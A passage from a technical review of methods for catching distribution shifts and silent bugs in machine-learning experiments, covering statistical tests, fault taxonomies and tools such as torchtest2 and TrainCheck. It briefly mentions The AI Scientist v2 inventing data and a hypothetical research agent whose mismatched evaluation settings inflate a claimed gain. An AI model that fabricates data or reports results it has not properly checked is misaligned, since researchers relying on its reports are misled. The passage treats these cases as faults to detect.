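With n rows in each sample, a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) is significant at the 5% level, meaning two samples from the same distribution would exceed this threshold only 5% of the time. The test assumes continuous values and flags a difference too rarely if many rows share the same value.

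The chi-square test compares the counts of a categorical feature. O is the observed count of a value in one sample, and E is the count to expect if both samples had the same distribution:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For a feature with two values, a chi-squared statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. This threshold is approximate, and a common rule of thumb is not to trust it if any expected count is below 5.

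Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many features at once. It uses a kernel, a function that gives a pair of rows a similarity near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart:

MMD² = (mean similarity within A) + (mean similarity within B) − 2 × (mean similarity between A and B)

MMD² is near zero if samples A and B come from the same distribution. The choice of kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. To find out how large a value chance can produce, a program pools the rows, splits them randomly into two groups and computes MMD² again. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), a paper on monitoring text classifiers, repeats this 1,000 times. It applies MMD to embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text.

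A domain classifier learns to tell which of two samples a row came from. The researcher trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If the samples are the same size and have the same distribution, its accuracy should be about 50%. The method fails if any column identifies the source. Oda (2026) warns in *What Changed?* that a row number or timestamp separates any two periods even if nothing relevant has changed.

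The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring. It divides a feature into bins, often ten, and compares the share of rows in each bin, p in one sample and q in the other:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

A common alarm limit is 0.2, whatever the sample size. The formula has no finite value if a bin is empty in only one of the two datasets, so programs replace the zero with a small constant.

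Google's validation system uses a simpler distance for categorical features, the largest change in any value's share:

d = max |p − q|

An engineer can read this number directly, since 0.04 means that some value's share has changed by four percentage points. The schema stores the limit for this number. The significance tests also assume that the rows are independent, but successive records from the same person or machine often are not.

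### Significant shifts and large shifts

With enough data, a significance test can detect differences too small to matter. Suppose a value makes up 10% of each of two datasets with 100 million rows. The difference between its two observed shares has a standard error of about 0.004 percentage points. A true change of 0.01 points is 2.4 standard errors, which is above the 1.96 threshold for significance. Google's distance for the same change would be about 0.0001, far below a limit such as 0.01.

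The largest change in any one value's share can miss a large shift when a feature has many rare values. If a shop sells 10,000 products in equal numbers and replaces them all with 10,000 new ones that also sell equally, each product's share changes by only 0.0001.

Research samples are often small enough to cause the opposite problem, in which a test misses a difference that matters. Suppose that an evaluation script really does lose 4% of a baseline's answers and none of the new method's. A researcher takes n responses from each method and compares the numbers of empty answers. If the baseline has k empty answers and the new method has none, the formula becomes

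χ² = 2nk / (2n − k)

For n = 50, three empty answers give a test statistic of 3.09 and four give 4.17, so exceeding 3.84 takes at least four. At a 4% rate, 50 answers would include only two empty ones on average, and the binomial probability of four or more is 14%. This is the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference.

Power falls further if the researcher tests several features. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the ten must be significant at 0.5%. This raises the chi-square limit from 3.84 to 7.88, and it takes eight empty answers to exceed it.

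| Responses from each method | Power, one test | Power, one of ten tests with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 57% | 5% |
| 200 | 96% | 55% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If a test on 50 responses detects no difference, that is therefore almost no evidence that the evaluations were equal. Reading the 50 baseline responses would very probably turn up at least one empty answer, so inspection works better than the test at this sample size.

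### *Failing Loudly*

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the best-known comparison of these methods. It used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals), and altered only the test data. Some alterations changed the images themselves, through noise, rotation, shifting, zooming or adversarial perturbation (small changes designed to fool a classifier). Others changed the mix of labels, for example by removing images of one class. Each alteration affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images, and the statistical tests were run on samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

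An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the researchers also tried reducing it to a few numbers before testing. One method used the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier assigns to the ten classes. Another used an untrained autoencoder, a network with random parameters that compresses the image. The researchers applied the KS test to each number separately, with a Bonferroni correction, and MMD to all the numbers together.

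| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS on the classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on the untrained autoencoder's output | 43% | 61% | – |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | – |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each method detected. KS on the classifier's probabilities did best overall. One likely reason is that its ten tests need a much milder correction than the 784 tests for the pixels of an MNIST image. Rabanser and colleagues did not run MMD on 10,000 images because the computation it needs grows too quickly.

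The averages hide large differences between shifts. When the test data contained only images of the digit zero, some of them rotated or moved, the best method detected the shift every time with 20 images. With 1,000 images, it detected the removal of zeros in only 40% of cases, and even with 10,000 it detected faint noise in only 10%.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested the original split of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers had treated as random. A KS test on images of the digit six gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the corrected significance threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. The difference did not appear to harm accuracy, but it shows that a standard research split can contain an unintended shift.

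### Later comparisons of tests and tools

*Failing Loudly* covered only images, and later work has not found one method that is best for all data. In *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*, Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026) compared 36 methods on simulated numerical data with 50 to 1,000 rows in total. Unlike most such comparisons, theirs did not promote a new method. They recommend combinations of four to six methods. In 90% to 95% of the scenarios, at least one method in the combination is almost as good as the best. A researcher who runs several tests has to correct for multiple testing, which removes some of the benefit.

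Software packages also differ in their default thresholds for reporting drift. *Open-Source Drift Detection Tools in Action* (Müller, Abdelaal and Stjelja, 2024) examined three tools on data from buildings. By default, Evidently AI raised an alarm for a feature if a test's p-value fell below 0.05 or a distance exceeded 0.1. It raised an alarm for the whole dataset if more than half the features had shifted. NannyML set its limits three standard deviations from the mean of the reference data. Even tests with the same name can give different results in different tools, so a report should state the package and settings as well as the test.

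PSI is especially unreliable on small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no shift. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 rows a day, but on an average of only 1.6 days with 200 rows. This is partly because, with ten bins and a large reference sample, an unchanged feature has an expected PSI of about 9/n for n rows. With 50 rows, that is 0.18, close to the limit of 0.2.

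Singh's results for the other tests need more caution. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm on about 1.5 of 30 unchanged days even with one feature, yet Singh reports at most 0.4 days for KS and MMD. The published figures are also identical with and without the Bonferroni correction, although the text describes a substantial reduction.

Rankings of detectors for continuous data streams conflict too. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) describes DDM, a method that monitors a model's error rate, as conservative and good at limiting false alarms. But in Oda's trials, DDM at its default settings raised alarms on 80% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The same paper ranks another method, ADWIN, first at finding true changes but finds it more prone to false alarms. Many such trials use artificial streams, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift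 Detection Methods* (2026) cautions that their simplified changes may not predict performance on real data.

For text, a test's result depends heavily on how a program turns words into numbers. In *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (2023), MMD gave an average p-value of 0.00 for one representation based on word frequencies, even when the researchers had introduced no shift. *ASK-NN* (2026) compares abstracts written by people with ones written by GPT-4. On real text embeddings, the false-alarm rate of its original test could differ from the chosen level, but a version that shuffles the sample labels kept the rate close to that level.

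A statistical test can detect a large difference between text samples even when the samples are small. *A Two-Sample Test of Text Generation Similarity* (2025) compared sets of 100 news articles from different categories. Its new test detected the difference in about 80% of trials, and competing tests in about 25%. A reader would notice a change from sports to business news without a test, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the tests detect subtler changes in wording or difficulty.

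### Harmful and harmless shifts

A detected shift may leave a model's accuracy unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. Statistical tests detected the shift, but the classifier remained accurate. To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the examples that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, then checking the model's accuracy on those. This takes far fewer labels than checking all the new data, but it concentrates on unusual examples and may exaggerate the overall loss of accuracy.

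*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) measures how well detectors distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, using 14 datasets with known shifts and two pretrained models for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful and seven harmless cases.

Their own detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the model to keep giving correct answers on some labelled reference rows but change its answers on the new rows. If the new rows resemble the reference rows, these goals conflict and the loss on the reference rows stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model can achieve both and the loss falls. CALD raises an alarm if the loss is lower than in nearly all of 50 trial runs on unshifted data.

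The averages below follow from the published rates, with equal weight for each dataset.

| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Test on the classifier's probabilities | 88% | 53% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

The nearest-neighbour detector fired equally often on both groups, so its alarms contained no information about harm. CALD with TabICL did best of these five, but still raised many false alarms. The comparison may favour it, because the researchers chose its learning rate using data they knew to be shifted, though they report similar average detection with a fixed rate. They prove that no detector that uses only features can identify harmful shifts perfectly, since accuracy depends on whether the shift moves examples into the region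 where the model makes mistakes.

A researcher who claims a 2.5-point gain can't ignore a shift that lowers one side's result by four points, although Nguyen and colleagues would count that shift as "harmless" in their narrow sense.

If both samples have labels, as research datasets usually do, a researcher can also ask which kind of shift occurred. Oda trains one domain classifier on the features alone and another on the features and labels. If Z records which sample a row came from, then

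I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y given X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term on the right measures covariate shift. The second is zero if P(Y given X) is unchanged, so it measures concept shift. In Oda's simulations, an ordinary domain classifier that saw only features missed every concept change. The two-part method made no errors in 40 runs, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%.

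Whether a shift is a concept change or a covariate shift affects what to do next. Retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% after one simulated concept change, but only from 89.4% to 89.6% after a covariate shift, where it used 2,000 new labels.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests for a subgroup of at least 5% of the data whose accuracy has fallen by more than five points. It applies the test to a model that detects toxic language, comparing online comments that mention women with other comments. The p-value was 0.00 for a drop in accuracy due to covariate shift and 0.83 for one due to concept shift. The test therefore found no evidence of concept shift, but this does not rule it out.

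### Comparisons within a one-off experiment

A single experiment usually contains several pairs of samples that a researcher can compare.

| Pair | Possible finding | What the comparison can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test split | The test questions are of a different type or difficulty | Test rows copied into the training set, which make the samples more alike |
| Data before and after filtering | The filter removed more of one type of example than intended | Wrong labels that are equally common before and after |
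| Supplied data and data the agent used | The agent added or invented examples | A random subsample, which has the same distribution |
| Outputs of two methods | The evaluations treated the methods differently | A fault that affects both methods equally |

A distribution test might catch invented data like that of The AI Scientist v2, but counting the rows is a better check for the system's subsamples.

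Researchers already use some of these comparisons. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) studies how to tell whether a model was trained on a particular set of texts by comparing that set with held-out texts. A difference in style between the two sets could be mistaken for a sign of training, so the study trains a small language model to tell them apart. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, borrows the KS test and PSI from production monitoring.

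Comparing the outputs of two methods needs more care, because different models are expected to produce different text. *You've Changed* (2025) shows that a KS test on features such as word count can tell pairs of language models apart. An alarm about response length would therefore be unsurprising in the invented experiment. The share of empty answers is a better feature to test, since a fair evaluation should leave few answers empty for either method.

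The baseline has 40 empty answers in 1,000 and the new method has none, so the largest change is 0.04. If both methods had the same rate, each would have 20 empty answers and 980 others, which gives

χ² = 2 × 20²/20 + 2 × 20²/980 ≈ 41

This is far above the limit of 3.84. The samples are not fully independent, because both methods answered the same questions. McNemar's test, which allows for matched pairs, gives (40 − 0)²/(40 + 0) = 40 and leads to the same conclusion.

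Other checks could miss the fault. In a KS test on the length of the extracted answers, the gap would be 0.04 if the other answers were equally long for both methods, below the test's limit of about 0.061. PSI depends on the constant that replaces the new method's zero share. It is 0.24 with a constant of 0.0001, which raises an alarm, and 0.15 with 0.001, which does not.

The size of the change matters more here than its statistical significance. The agent claims a gain of 0.025, and a 0.04 difference in the share of unanswered questions is large enough to account for all of it.

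## Silent bugs: what the collections of real faults show

A comparison of distributions can show that two methods' outputs differ, but the cause is often a mistake in the training or evaluation code. To learn which mistakes programmers make, researchers have collected real faults from bug reports, forum questions and interviews, and sorted them into taxonomies. These collections are good evidence of how silent bugs arise, but much weaker evidence of how common each type is.

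### How researchers build a fault taxonomy

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, studied programs that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, the most popular libraries for building neural networks. They worked in four steps:

1. They gathered bug reports and code changes from GitHub, where programmers share code, and questions from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions.
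2. At least two researchers read each of 1,059 items and labelled the cause of the fault. They had to settle 111 conflicts in meetings. Only 149 items described a fault specific to deep learning.
3. They interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, which added 226 labelled faults.
4. They grouped the labels into categories and asked 21 other developers whether they had met faults of each kind.

The resulting collection has 375 faults of 92 types, grouped under five headings: the model, tensors (arrays of numbers) and inputs, training, GPU usage, and use of the library's functions. For 13 of the 15 categories in the survey, at least half the developers had encountered such a fault. This confirms that the categories are familiar to developers, but it doesn't measure how often the faults occur.

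Only one fault, missing preprocessing, was among the five most frequent in both the written sources and the interviews. Wrong tensor shapes came up 21 times in the written sources and five times in the interviews, while wrong training labels came up once in the written sources and 12 times in the interviews.

Researchers also measure whether people who label the same cases independently agree. The usual measure is kappa:

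κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

In *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021), three readers decided which of 1,168 bug reports about Keras described silent bugs. Based on their published votes, any two readers agreed on 95.5% of the reports on average. Chance alone would produce 84.9% agreement, because so few reports qualified. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore about 0.70. This is close to the 0.705 the paper reports and is usually regarded as good. It shows that the readers applied the definition in much the same way, but not that the reports represent all silent bugs.

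### The main collections

An early collection, *An Empirical Study on TensorFlow Program Bugs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), contains 175 bugs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It sorts them into seven kinds of cause, including unsuitable model settings, mismatched tensor shapes and misuse of TensorFlow's functions. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) covers five libraries and uses the earlier list of causes. Both studies, like Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy, mix silent bugs with bugs that crash the program.

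Later researchers collected silent bugs separately. Tambon and colleagues studied those in the code of Keras and TensorFlow. *Investigating and Detecting Silent Bugs in PyTorch Programs* (Hong, Sun and colleagues, 2024) collects bugs in users' own programs from PyTorch's official forum. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers bugs in the program that translates PyTorch models into faster code.

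| Collection | Silent bugs kept | Largest categories |
|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues, Keras and TensorFlow | 77 from 1,168 reports | Wrong calculation 30%, wrong parameter setting 21%, wrong displayed message 19%, wrong saving or reloading 13% |
| Hong and colleagues, PyTorch programs | 365 from 14,523 posts | Training and execution 54%, model 25%, data 16%, GPU usage 5% |
| Li and colleagues, PyTorch compiler | 116 from 2,542 reports | Operators (single mathematical operations) 38%, memory 34%, recorded calculations 20% |

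The rows are not comparable, because Tambon and colleagues sorted bugs by effect, Hong and colleagues by cause, and Li and colleagues by the part of the compiler at fault. Their definitions of a silent bug also differ. Tambon and colleagues include bugs that affect only the display, such as a progress bar that printed hundreds of thousands of equals signs. They rated 13 of the 23 wrong-calculation bugs at the top of their four-level impact scale, which means the bugs change the model's results.

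The most common specific causes in Hong and colleagues' collection were an unsuitable loss or activation function (62 bugs), a missing or misplaced training step (56) and a break in the chain of calculations that PyTorch uses to compute gradients (47). A language model first filtered the posts, and it had classified only 74.4% of posts correctly in a trial. Hong and colleagues read the posts it kept but not those it rejected, so they may have missed some silent bugs.

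### Bugs in the training script

A silent bug can be in the user's script, in the library or compiler that runs it, or in the hardware. Hong and colleagues give a missing call to `zero_grad()` as one example of a script bug.

A training program uses gradients to set the direction and size of each change to a parameter. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the stored one, so the script has to reset the stored value to zero before the next step. If the programmer forgets the reset, every step uses the sum of all the gradients so far.

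Take a model with one parameter w, a loss of w² and a gradient of 2w. Training starts at w = 1, and each step subtracts 0.1 times the stored gradient.

| Step | Loss with the reset | Loss without the reset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.07 | 1.01 |

For three steps the faulty program appears to learn faster than the correct one. Then the accumulated gradient carries w past the best value, and the loss rises. In a large model, this can look like the result of an unsuitable learning rate or poor data. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer who improves the dataset may get better results and wrongly conclude that the data caused the problem.

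### Bugs in the library or compiler

Tambon and colleagues describe a bug in how Keras calculated the average loss. Keras averaged the batch losses without allowing for a smaller last batch. With three examples and a batch size of two, the first batch had a mean loss of 10 and the second, with one example, had a loss of 9. Keras reported (10 + 9)/2 = 9.5, but the correct average is (2 × 10 + 1 × 9)/3, or about 9.67.

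The bug affected only the reported loss, because training used the correct gradients. The error is usually small. With 1,000 examples in batches of 64, the last batch has 40 examples and gets 6.25% of the weight in the average instead of 4%. But a researcher who evaluated two models with different batch sizes would be comparing two slightly different averages.

Another bug report concerns a Keras model whose accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it. Tambon and colleagues attribute the drop to changed parameters. But the loss stayed at zero, which suggests that the model was intact and the program miscalculated its accuracy after reloading it. The cause of a silent bug can be hard to establish even with a small program that reproduces it.

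The compiler can introduce errors into a correct script. It records a model's calculations as a graph and reuses the graph on later calls if certain conditions still hold. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a model adds one to a counter on each call and returns the next number from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5. The conditions for reuse did not cover the counter, so the compiler used an outdated graph for the last two calls. A test that called the model four times or fewer would have passed.

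Li and colleagues cite a compiler bug that prevented the language model OLMo from converging during training. Of 296 reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, 57 were about wrong outputs from compiled models, almost as many as were about compiler crashes.

### Faults in the hardware

Defective hardware can also spoil a training run without an error message. Suppose two GPUs hold copies of the same model, and each computes a gradient from half the batch. They exchange gradients and apply the average, so the copies should stay identical.

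If two GPUs compute gradients of 0.6 and 0.2 for the same parameter, both should use the average, 0.4. If a faulty connection causes the first GPU to receive the second gradient as zero, it uses 0.3 while the other uses 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 1, the parameter becomes 0.97 on the first GPU and 0.96 on the second. The loss is still an ordinary number, but the GPUs now compute later gradients from different copies of the model.

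The taxonomies contain little about such faults. Their categories for GPU usage cover mistakes in the user's code, such as selecting the wrong device, rather than defective hardware. It can also be unclear whether a fault comes from the hardware or the software. One developer in Tambon and colleagues' survey reported that TensorFlow on a GPU returned zeros, without an error message, when a program looked up a negative position in a table.

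### Bugs that never reach a collection

A silent bug enters a collection only if somebody notices a strange result, suspects the program and reports it. Most collections also require a confirmed explanation. Tambon and colleagues used only closed reports, Hong and colleagues used only forum questions marked as solved, and Li and colleagues excluded 93 reports that developers had not confirmed. These filters make the labels more reliable but leave out the bugs that are hardest to explain.

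Uneven reporting can greatly change the share of silent bugs in a collection. Suppose programmers report half of all crashes but only one silent bug in 20. If a collection then has nine crashes for every silent bug, silent bugs would be slightly more common than crashes in the programs it came from.

Silent bugs can go unreported for years. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used a language model to turn old bug reports into tests for similar functions. In PyTorch they found 31 silent bugs that nobody had reported, and 74% of these had been there more than three years. Comparing results from a CPU and a GPU, a standard way to find such bugs, could not have detected 96% of them. These results don't show how many silent bugs remain.

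Forum questions also over-represent beginners. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed some of Stack Overflow's most active answerers, who all agreed that its questions do not fully represent the problems of real projects, and one described many of them as beginners' questions. In the 2018 collection of TensorFlow bugs, confusion about how the library organises its calculations appeared on Stack Overflow but not in the GitHub projects. Hong and colleagues chose most of their posts by number of views, which probably favours common beginners' mistakes. However, they found that developers with more than a year's experience also asked about simple silent bugs.

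None of these collections consists of training code written by AI agents, so the shares they report may not apply to such code. An agent might rarely forget a standard step such as resetting the gradients, but make other mistakes more often than people do. *Into the Unknown* found that mismatches between paper and code were common, but did not separate silent bugs from errors in the write-up. Bugs in libraries, compilers and hardware can affect an experiment whether a person or an agent wrote its code.

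### How real the faults in benchmarks are

Developers of debugging tools test them on benchmarks of real faults, each with a faulty program and a repaired version. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined 490 faults from five such benchmarks, of which 305 were suitable for their analysis. They set four conditions for realism:

- The faulty code matches the code in the original report.
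- The repair matches the repair in the original report.
- The training data are the same as in the original report.
- The training data are realistic.

Only 47 of the 305 faults, or 15.4%, met all four criteria. In one case, a programmer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test images, and correcting this raised accuracy from 10% to 95%. The benchmark's repair also changed two activation functions and the batch size, so a tool that found only the real mistake could be marked wrong.

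In another case, a model could not predict negative numbers because its last layer turned them into zero. The benchmark's designers trained the model on the list of correct answers from the forum post, which they arranged in eight columns, instead of on the original dataset.

Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 of the faults, having waived the two data conditions for one benchmark of tensor-shape faults, and succeeded with 49. Some of the failures may have come from running four of the five benchmarks on recent versions of the libraries. Their criteria are also strict. A fault with altered code can still be useful for testing a tool, even if it is poor evidence of what programmers get wrong.

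The test for whether a fault has been reproduced favours faults with large effects. Jahangirova and colleagues ran each program 20 times. If the fault lowered performance, they required the worst repaired run to be at least as good as the best faulty run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the average gap between repaired and faulty runs has to be about 3.7 points for a fault to typically pass. A silent bug that lowers the score by 2.5 points would usually fail this test, although it could reverse the conclusion of an experiment.

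The benchmarks also cover the types of fault unevenly. One consists entirely of tensor-shape faults, which often stop the program, and it supplied 142 of the 305 cases. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) sorts a selection of faults from Defects4ML, another of the five benchmarks, into Humbatova and colleagues' categories. It lists 25 faults, including seven unsuitable hyperparameters and five wrong activation functions, but none in validation or testing.

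### The invented experiment's place in the taxonomies

The invented agent's fault is in the configuration of the user's script, since the library applied the token limits it was given. It fits best under validation and testing in Humbatova and colleagues' taxonomy, a category of faults that 60% of the surveyed developers had encountered. In Hong and colleagues' taxonomy, it is closest to flawed evaluation operations, which account for 27 of the 365 bugs, but their main example is a script that does not switch the model from training to evaluation mode. Both categories describe a mistake within one program, whereas each of the agent's token limits is valid by itself and the fault appears only when someone compares the two evaluations.

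## Checks that detect silent bugs before and during training

A tool that searches for silent bugs has to compare the training code's behaviour with some standard of correct behaviour. Checks on a single batch use properties that hold for almost every neural network, so they need no reference run or implementation. Other tools need recordings of correct training runs, or a second implementation of the same model that the researcher already trusts.

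### Checks on a single batch

A batch here is the small group of examples that the training program processes in one step. Before training, a classifier knows nothing about its task, so it should give each of C classes a probability of about 1/C. The log-loss is then

−ln(1/C) = ln C

An untrained classifier that gives ten classes equal probability should have a starting cross-entropy loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. A starting loss of 5 would mean that the model typically gives the right class a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, which can happen if the initial weights of the last layer are too large. A starting loss of 74 on a batch of 32 examples would suggest that the code adds up the losses instead of averaging them, since 32 × 2.30 is about 74. The check can't detect wrong labels, because an untrained model does equally badly on any labels. It also doesn't apply to a model whose output layer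 already has trained weights, as is usual when fine-tuning a language model.

Every parameter that training is supposed to change should receive a gradient. If a parameter has no gradient, the programmer may have defined its layer but never called it, or cut the chain of calculations that leads back to the parameter. A gradient of exactly zero is less conclusive, because some models start with certain layers set to zero by design. The programmer also has to choose the right quantity to differentiate. A classifier's output probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero for every parameter even in a correct model. Multiplying each probability by a different random number before adding them avoids this problem.

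In most models, the prediction for one example should not depend on the other examples in the batch. To test this, a program runs the model on a batch, replaces the first example with a copy of the second, and runs it again. Every output except the first should stay the same.

Finally, a correct program should be able to memorise one batch. If it trains on the same few examples for a hundred steps or more, the loss should fall to a small fraction of its initial value. This commonly recommended test misses many bugs, because a model can memorise a few examples even if it ignores half of its input.

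*Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) presented TheDeepChecker, a library that checks properties like these for simple networks in TensorFlow. In *torchtest2*, Gwardys (2026) describes a newer library for PyTorch and tests it on both injected and real bugs. The newer library runs 18 checks with one call and takes about a second on a typical model.

### torchtest2 on injected and real bugs

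Gwardys inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into working models and used the results to improve the library. He then froze the library and ran it on 191 models from architecture families it had not been tested on. Fifteen of the 17 kinds of bug applied to these models, which produced 2,561 faulty versions. A tool was counted as detecting a bug only if it flagged the faulty model and passed the same model without the bug.

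torchtest2 detected 78% of the bugs. The checks of an older library, torchtest, detected 40%, and a monitor that watched 100 training steps for symptoms such as vanishing gradients detected 48%. Memorising one batch detected 22%. The table shows the results for some of the bugs.

| Injected bug | torchtest2 | Older checks | Training monitor | Memorising one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layer is never called | 94% | 76% | 87% | 0% |
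| The learning rate is zero | 94% | 76% | 87% | 96% |
| Half the input features never reach the model | 98% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Training changes a layer that should stay fixed | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The model mixes examples within a batch | 61% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Initial weights are ten times too large | 16% | 3% | 29% | 0% |
| Dropout stays on during evaluation | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. torchtest2 reported dropout in 70% of the cases in the table's last row, but as a warning, because some researchers leave it on deliberately. The table does not include warnings as detections.

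The library reported failures in 11 of the 191 unmodified models, compared with 45 for the older checks and 24 for the monitor. Over three runs with different random seeds, 14 models failed at least once. Gwardys judged that eight of these results were correct and five were false alarms, and he traced the remaining one to his own reduced configuration of the model. The correct results included three language models that ignored the mask marking padding tokens.

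In an earlier trial, the batch test had exposed a bug that loss and accuracy curves would not have revealed. The bug was in GCViT, an image classifier from the widely used library timm. GCViT divides each image into windows and gives every window a summary of the whole image. The code assigned the summaries in the wrong order, so some windows received the summary of a different image, and the prediction for one image could depend on the other images in the batch.

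Results on real bugs were much less favourable. Gwardys examined 28 PyTorch problems from Stack Overflow whose code other researchers had reproduced. Thirteen stopped the program, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent. A tool that examines a model before training could in principle detect only three of those nine, and only three of 18 silent training errors from a second collection. Gwardys was able to test five of the bugs, and torchtest2 flagged all five, three of them only with warnings. It raised no alarm on the corrected versions.

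The bugs these checks could not detect were mostly in code around the model, such as a training loop that never resets the gradients or a program that shuffles inputs and labels separately. Gwardys also wrote the benchmark, reimplemented the competing tools and chose the monitor's thresholds himself, so the comparison between tools is less certain than the finding about which bugs the checks can detect.

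### Invariants from correct runs

Checking the training loop requires some knowledge of what a correct loop does. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, describe TrainCheck, a tool that extracts this knowledge from correct example programs. It looks for invariants, statements that must hold at every step of a correct run, and then monitors a new run for violations:

1. It records the function calls in the example programs and the changes to the model and the optimizer, the component that updates the parameters.
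2. It fills in templates to produce candidate statements, such as "function A always runs before function B" or "these two variables are always equal".
3. It searches the recordings for cases where each candidate holds and cases where it fails.
4. It looks for a condition that separates the two groups. If it finds one, the candidate becomes an invariant that applies only under that condition. Otherwise it discards the candidate.
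5. It records only the relevant calls and variables in the new run and reports each violation.

A fault in the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, shows why the condition in step 4 is essential. The developers trained it on 384 GPUs, dividing some layers among GPUs and keeping a full copy of the small normalisation layers on each. A bug in the DeepSpeed library limited the size of the gradients for the normalisation layers on only one GPU, so the copies gradually diverged. The loss looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice the fault.

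The statement "parameters are equal on all GPUs" is false for most of such a model because different GPUs hold different parts of the divided layers. In the example recordings, it failed 38 times for every time it held, so a tool that kept only statements with strong statistical support would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the statement held when a label marked the layer as copied, and kept it with that condition. TrainCheck needed only a two-GPU run of a much smaller model to learn this rule. In a reproduction of the bug, the faulty code first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported the bug in the third.

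Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and size of the gradients found only two. TrainCheck's report identified the exact cause in ten of the 18 cases. In one of the two missed cases, training stopped too early because the program had miscalculated the number of steps, which was stored in a type of ordinary variable that TrainCheck doesn't record. In the other, the program left some weights out of a saved model.

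The result depends on having suitable example programs. In a repeat of the test on the errors TrainCheck had detected, with examples chosen at random, two runs of the same program with different settings were enough to detect 91% of the errors on average. Two similar programs detected 82%, and five general tutorials detected 76%. One error involved a mixture-of-experts model, and only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trained such a model.

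TrainCheck's false-alarm rate on working programs stayed below 2% when it had learned from five or six examples, and below 5% with two or three. But six examples produce about 3,000 invariants, and if 2% of those fired wrongly, an engineer would have 60 false alarms to read. The researchers cut the list to 100 invariants, favouring those for functions that are less thoroughly tested or more likely to change.

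In one case, a user created the optimizer before preparing the model for several GPUs, so the optimizer held outdated parameters and the model did not learn. Using invariants from a single example program, TrainCheck raised 100 alarms, of which 52 were correct. Of the correct alarms, 33 were for a parameter-update function that never ran, and 18 were for an optimizer step that did no calculations. Of the 48 false alarms, 26 were for never calling ReLU, which the example program used but the user's model did not need.

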